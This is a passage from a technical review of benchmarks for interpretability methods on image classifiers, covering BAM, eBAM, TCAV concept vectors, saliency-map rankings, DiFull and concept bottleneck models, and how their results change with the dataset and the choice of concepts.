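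Other cues, such as a slight blur, a colour tint or the noise of a particular camera, affect every pixel. BAM's pixel scores cannot test these cues because there is no region over which to average a saliency map. The model contrast score could still test a concept method such as TCAV, which needs no mask. Someone could blur every bamboo forest in the training set, check that the network relies on the blur, and use "blurred" as the concept. TCAV's success with dogs is a poor guide to the result, because it missed the blurred backgrounds in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

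### Do the rankings carry over?

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2019 comparison is the eBAM test in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. After discarding unrecognisable fragments, the researchers had 53 object classes with enough objects, which they combined with 100 scenes to make 2,646,328 training images. They trained a ResNet50 and a VGG16, an older type of network, and tested five pixel methods, four of which had also been in Yang and Kim's comparison. The fifth, contrastive excitation backpropagation (CEBP), traces the evidence for a class back through the network and subtracts the evidence against it. They did not test a concept method, so the eBAM results can't be used to check TCAV's high score.

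The table shows the average importance of the pasted object on ResNet50. The paper does not report the ratios in the last column, but they can be calculated from its figures.

| Method | Object model | Scene model | Difference (MCS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 |
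| GradCAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 |
| CEBP | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 11.7 |

GradCAM had the highest contrast on both networks, as it had among the pixel methods on BAM. But it gives high values to everything, and even in the scene model, which does not need the object, it gave the object about ten times as much importance as the other methods. If contrast is calculated by dividing the object model's value by the scene model's instead of subtracting, CEBP ranks first and GradCAM third.

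The researchers saw the same problem and proposed a score based on the object's share of each map's total importance. GradCAM came last on this score on ResNet50, with 0.205 against 0.653 for CEBP, but second on VGG16, with 0.693 against 0.774. They attribute the change to resolution. GradCAM's map has 7 by 7 cells on ResNet50 and 14 by 14 on VGG16. An object that is a third to half as wide as the picture spans only about two to three and a half cells on ResNet50, so the map assigns much of the object's importance to the surrounding scene.

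The plain gradient again did best on input dependence, but GradCAM, which had matched it on BAM, fell behind on ResNet50. The rankings also changed when the researchers trained the same type of network with different settings. They call it "questionable" to generalise a ranking from BAM or eBAM to other datasets, though they still recommend such tests for developing new methods.

These results agree more with the asymmetry that Yang and Kim proposed than with their ranking. Guided Backpropagation, which had barely responded to changes in BAM's networks, had the lowest contrast on ResNet50 and the second lowest on VGG16. It therefore failed on both tests, but the second test also used pasted objects.

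Gevaert and colleagues studied how well results from one dataset hold on another, using eight ordinary datasets and scores that need no pasted objects. Their clearest comparison is between MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Both use pictures of the same size, and the two classifiers had the same simple design. Most explanation methods beat random maps on nearly every score on MNIST, but on FashionMNIST several of them, including Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and the GradCAM family, did much worse than the rest.

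Gevaert and colleagues also compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a slower method based on it. On most scores, DeepSHAP did better for 60% to 80% of ImageNet pictures, while DeepLIFT did better for most MNIST digits. Someone who chose between them using MNIST, the easier dataset, would have picked the wrong one for ImageNet. The two datasets also had different classifiers, so the comparison does not show whether the pictures or the classifiers caused the reversal. They recommend testing methods again for every use.

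### The pictures that define a concept

With a concept method, changing the example pictures can change the answer even when the network stays the same.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene classifier using two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Their simplest method predicts the classifier's answer from a list of the things in each photograph, then reports the things with the largest weights. For corn fields, the Pascal explanation included "dog" but the ADE20k explanation did not. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, so ADE20k provides far fewer examples of how the classifier responds to dogs.

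They then trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each collection. The CAVs recognised their concepts reasonably well, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine of about 0.08, an angle of 85 degrees. For "rock" the cosine was slightly negative. These angles alone do not prove that the explanations differ, because perpendicular CAVs can still lead to the same TCAV score. For example, if a class score rises equally with two activations, its derivative is positive along both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

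Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, ranked the concepts by importance, expressed each rank as a fraction of the list's length, and compared the rankings from ADE20k and Pascal. Under TCAV, the important concepts moved by an average of 0.41 between the two rankings. If the second ranking were random, a concept at the top of the first would move by 0.5 on average, and one in the middle by 0.25.

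The results of a reference method that used human labels instead of CAVs also changed by 0.41, so bad CAVs cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of pictures affected which method looked best. With ADE20k, TCAV's ranks differed from the reference by 0.13, less than the ranks of two rival methods did (0.16 and 0.19). With Pascal, TCAV's ranks differed by 0.41 and the rivals' by 0.18 and 0.20.

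Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend example pictures that resemble the network's training data. Yang and Kim trained their "dog" CAV on BAM's own pictures, which fits this recommendation as closely as possible and makes BAM an easy case for TCAV. Training the CAV on ordinary photographs of dogs and applying it to the same networks would be closer to normal use and would also stop the CAV from relying on pasted outlines.

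### What a CAV picks up besides the concept

Nicolson and colleagues studied how a CAV can come to represent more than the concept it is named after. They generated pictures of small shapes with different colours and textures, and trained networks on several versions of this dataset. When every combination was equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs became slightly similar. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for a single concept.

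In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with a striped triangle. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red, and that the similarity between the CAVs caused the high score. However, red was evidence for a triangle in that dataset, so a network could raise its output slightly for red triangles and still recognise the others. Changing a shape's colour and measuring the output would show whether the network used red.

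In BAM's standard set, objects and scenes are independent, so a CAV for "dog" is unlikely to also capture "bedroom". Ordinary photographs don't guarantee this independence, which makes BAM an easier test in this respect. The CAV can still mix the object with the scene in BAM variants where dogs appear in only some scenes.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right, then applied them to a network that recognised striped triangles on the left. The left-hand CAV had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand one often scored no differently from random CAVs. BAM pastes objects at random positions, which should prevent this when the user has enough examples. In the experiment with bathrooms and showers, Goyal and colleagues always pasted the object in the same place. Their CAV may therefore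 have represented the object only at that spot, which would work for their pictures but be less useful for photographs.

A CAV's accuracy also depends on the negative examples, the pictures without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues built CAVs for a network that diagnoses skin cancer. When the negative examples were random pictures, the CAVs for clinical features were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature. CAVs for rulers and dark borders, which have nothing to do with the disease, reached 80% to 90%. A pasted dog is more like the ruler than like an irregular streak in a mole, so a good result for "dog" may not be strong evidence that a method works for the concepts doctors care about.

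### A planted tag and a badly chosen list

Piratla and colleagues also ran a planted-cue test. They put a letter, U or Z, in the top left corner of photographs of cars and planes. In one training set every car had a U, in another half of them did, and in the third none did. They trained a small network on each set and asked how important "U" was for "car", using a list of twelve concepts: the two letters, seven concepts related to cars and three related to planes.

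The paper's own method, U-ACE, gave the letter U less importance as it became rarer on cars, and so did the rival methods. But the expected answers were based on how often the letter appeared, not on swapping letters and checking how the network's output changed. The pictures used for the explanations also had the same mixture of letters as the training pictures. A method that ignored the network and reported only how often U appeared with cars would therefore have passed the test.

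In a harder version of the test, Piratla and colleagues added up to 50 animal concepts unrelated to cars or planes. U-ACE still ranked the twelve original concepts highly, but the rankings from the two rival methods, O-CBM and Y-CBM, got worse as the list grew. Both rivals fit a linear model that predicts the class score from all the concept scores at once, and each extra concept is another chance for noise to produce a large weight. If each irrelevant concept had an independent 5% chance of outranking the relevant one, the relevant concept would stay on top 60% of the time with ten irrelevant concepts, but only 8% of the time with 50.

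U-ACE reduces the weights of concepts whose scores are uncertain. In a simplified model with many input dimensions, the weight for concept $k$ is approximately

$$v_k=\frac{u_k\cdot w}{u_k\cdot u_k+\lambda\sigma_k^2}.$$

Here $w$ is the direction that determines the class score, $u_k$ is the concept's average direction, $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise in that direction, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly noise lowers the weight. An irrelevant concept is perpendicular to $w$, so its weight is 0.

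A list can also be too short. Suppose the score depends only on direction $u$, and the list has two concepts that point almost entirely along another direction, $v$:

$$c_1=0.02u+0.98v,\qquad c_2=0.01u+0.99v.$$

Neither concept is closely related to the score, but an ordinary linear fit can reproduce $u$ exactly as $99c_1-98c_2$, which gives both concepts very large weights. For a scene model, this could happen if the concept list had "dog" and "backpack" but not "bed". In the simplified model, U-ACE would give both concepts weights of 0.01 or less. TCAV avoids this error because it scores one concept at a time.

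Piratla and colleagues then tested the methods on ImageNet photographs, using 40 classes for which annotators had already identified a misleading feature, such as a door for the class "doormat". From a list of 2,020 concepts, O-CBM ranked the known feature in its top ten for 14 classes, Y-CBM for 22 and U-ACE for 25. All three had passed the basic test with letters, which did not reveal this large difference. These figures don't account for false alarms, and the network may not use every feature that annotators consider misleading.

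### Other ways to know the answer

Changing the network instead of the pictures gives a stronger guarantee that part of an image does not affect a score. The DiFull test from *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid, and the network processes each one separately, with a separate output stage for each. The score for the top left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three, so any importance an attribution map gives them for that score is an error.

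In DiFull, the researchers put images of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. A method that highlights anything resembling a dog will mark both dogs, although only one can affect the score. In an ordinary grid test, where the connections are intact, marking the second dog might be correct. The researchers show an example in which one breed did influence the score for another. They acknowledge that DiFull's setting is artificial and differs from that of typical networks. BAM uses ordinary networks, and its weakness is that the pictures are artificial.

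DiFull would need some changes to work with TCAV, because the derivative of the class score with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly 0. Every concept in that photograph would therefore get a TCAV score of 0 instead of the 0.5 expected for an unused concept.

| Test | What fixes the answer | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAM, standard set | Balanced data and accuracy checks | Objects matter more to the object model than to the scene model | How much they matter, and which parts of the scene matter |
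| Letters on cars and planes | How often each letter appears | The letter predicts the label | Whether the network relies on the letter |
| Coloured shapes | Class definitions and high accuracy | The network uses the concepts that define the class | Whether it also uses other concepts |
| DiFull | Missing connections | The other photographs have no effect | Which parts of the remaining photograph matter |

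Nicolson and colleagues built their coloured shapes partly because they thought BAM could not show whether a network uses a concept. This criticism is fair for the scene model but too strong for the object model, because high accuracy on balanced data is evidence that the object model uses the concept, just as it is with the coloured shapes.

### Concept methods in 2025 and 2026

Several groups of researchers, including Nicolson and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues, have considered BAM and decided against it. Gevaert and colleagues left it out because BAM's scores work only with its own dataset. Two recent papers on concept methods also use other data. Two papers are too few to show how rare BAM has become, but they show what researchers test instead.

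In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) study concept bottleneck models. These networks predict a set of named concepts, then compute the class from those predictions alone, so anyone can see each concept's weight. But a concept's name can be misleading. For example, the network may predict "leg" from the background if the two usually appear together.

The EA-CBM model learns from outlines that show where each concept is. The test draws a 90 by 90 pixel window around the peak of a concept's heat map and counts a hit if the window touches the right region. On six datasets with marked regions, EA-CBM scored 83% to 99.9%, between 8.6 and 42.2 points above the next best method on each.

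The most useful comparison is with the same model trained without the outlines. On FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, both versions classified 94.6% of the pictures correctly and predicted the concepts almost perfectly, but the hit rate was 99.6% with the outlines and 33.2% without them. A bottleneck model can therefore predict concepts correctly while its heat maps highlight the wrong places. However, the test is lenient, because in a picture 224 pixels wide, a peak at a random position would count as a hit for a 30 by 30 region about 29% of the time if the region is not near the edge.

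A heat map in the right place does not prove that the concept predictor relies on that region, so Yan and colleagues also removed regions from the pictures. Removing the right region lowered the concept's score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations on average, depending on the dataset, while removing a control region lowered it by at most 0.21. This is close to a direct test of what the concept predictor uses, but BAM's variants would allow a stricter one. If dogs appear only in bamboo forests during training, the experimenter could test whether the model still predicts a dog when one is pasted into a bedroom, and whether it predicts one in an empty bamboo forest.

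*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) explains ordinary classifiers. The method learns to match a classifier's activations to CLIP's representations of pictures, then locates each concept and calculates how much it contributed to the prediction. Kuroki and Yamasaki checked the locations against outlines drawn by people. On ResNet50, 24.7% of the concept regions passed their accuracy threshold, compared with 19.9% and 11.4% for two older methods.

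Kuroki and Yamasaki could not check the contributions in the same way because no correct values were available, so they judged them from examples. In one example, a network misclassified an indigo bunting as a goldfinch, and according to the method, "yellow" had counted heavily against the right answer. Covering the yellow areas corrected the mistake, which is good evidence that the method was right about that picture. Kuroki and Yamasaki describe the lack of a numerical test for contributions as an open problem that other methods share. BAM's object and scene models would allow a limited test, since "dog" should contribute more in the object model.
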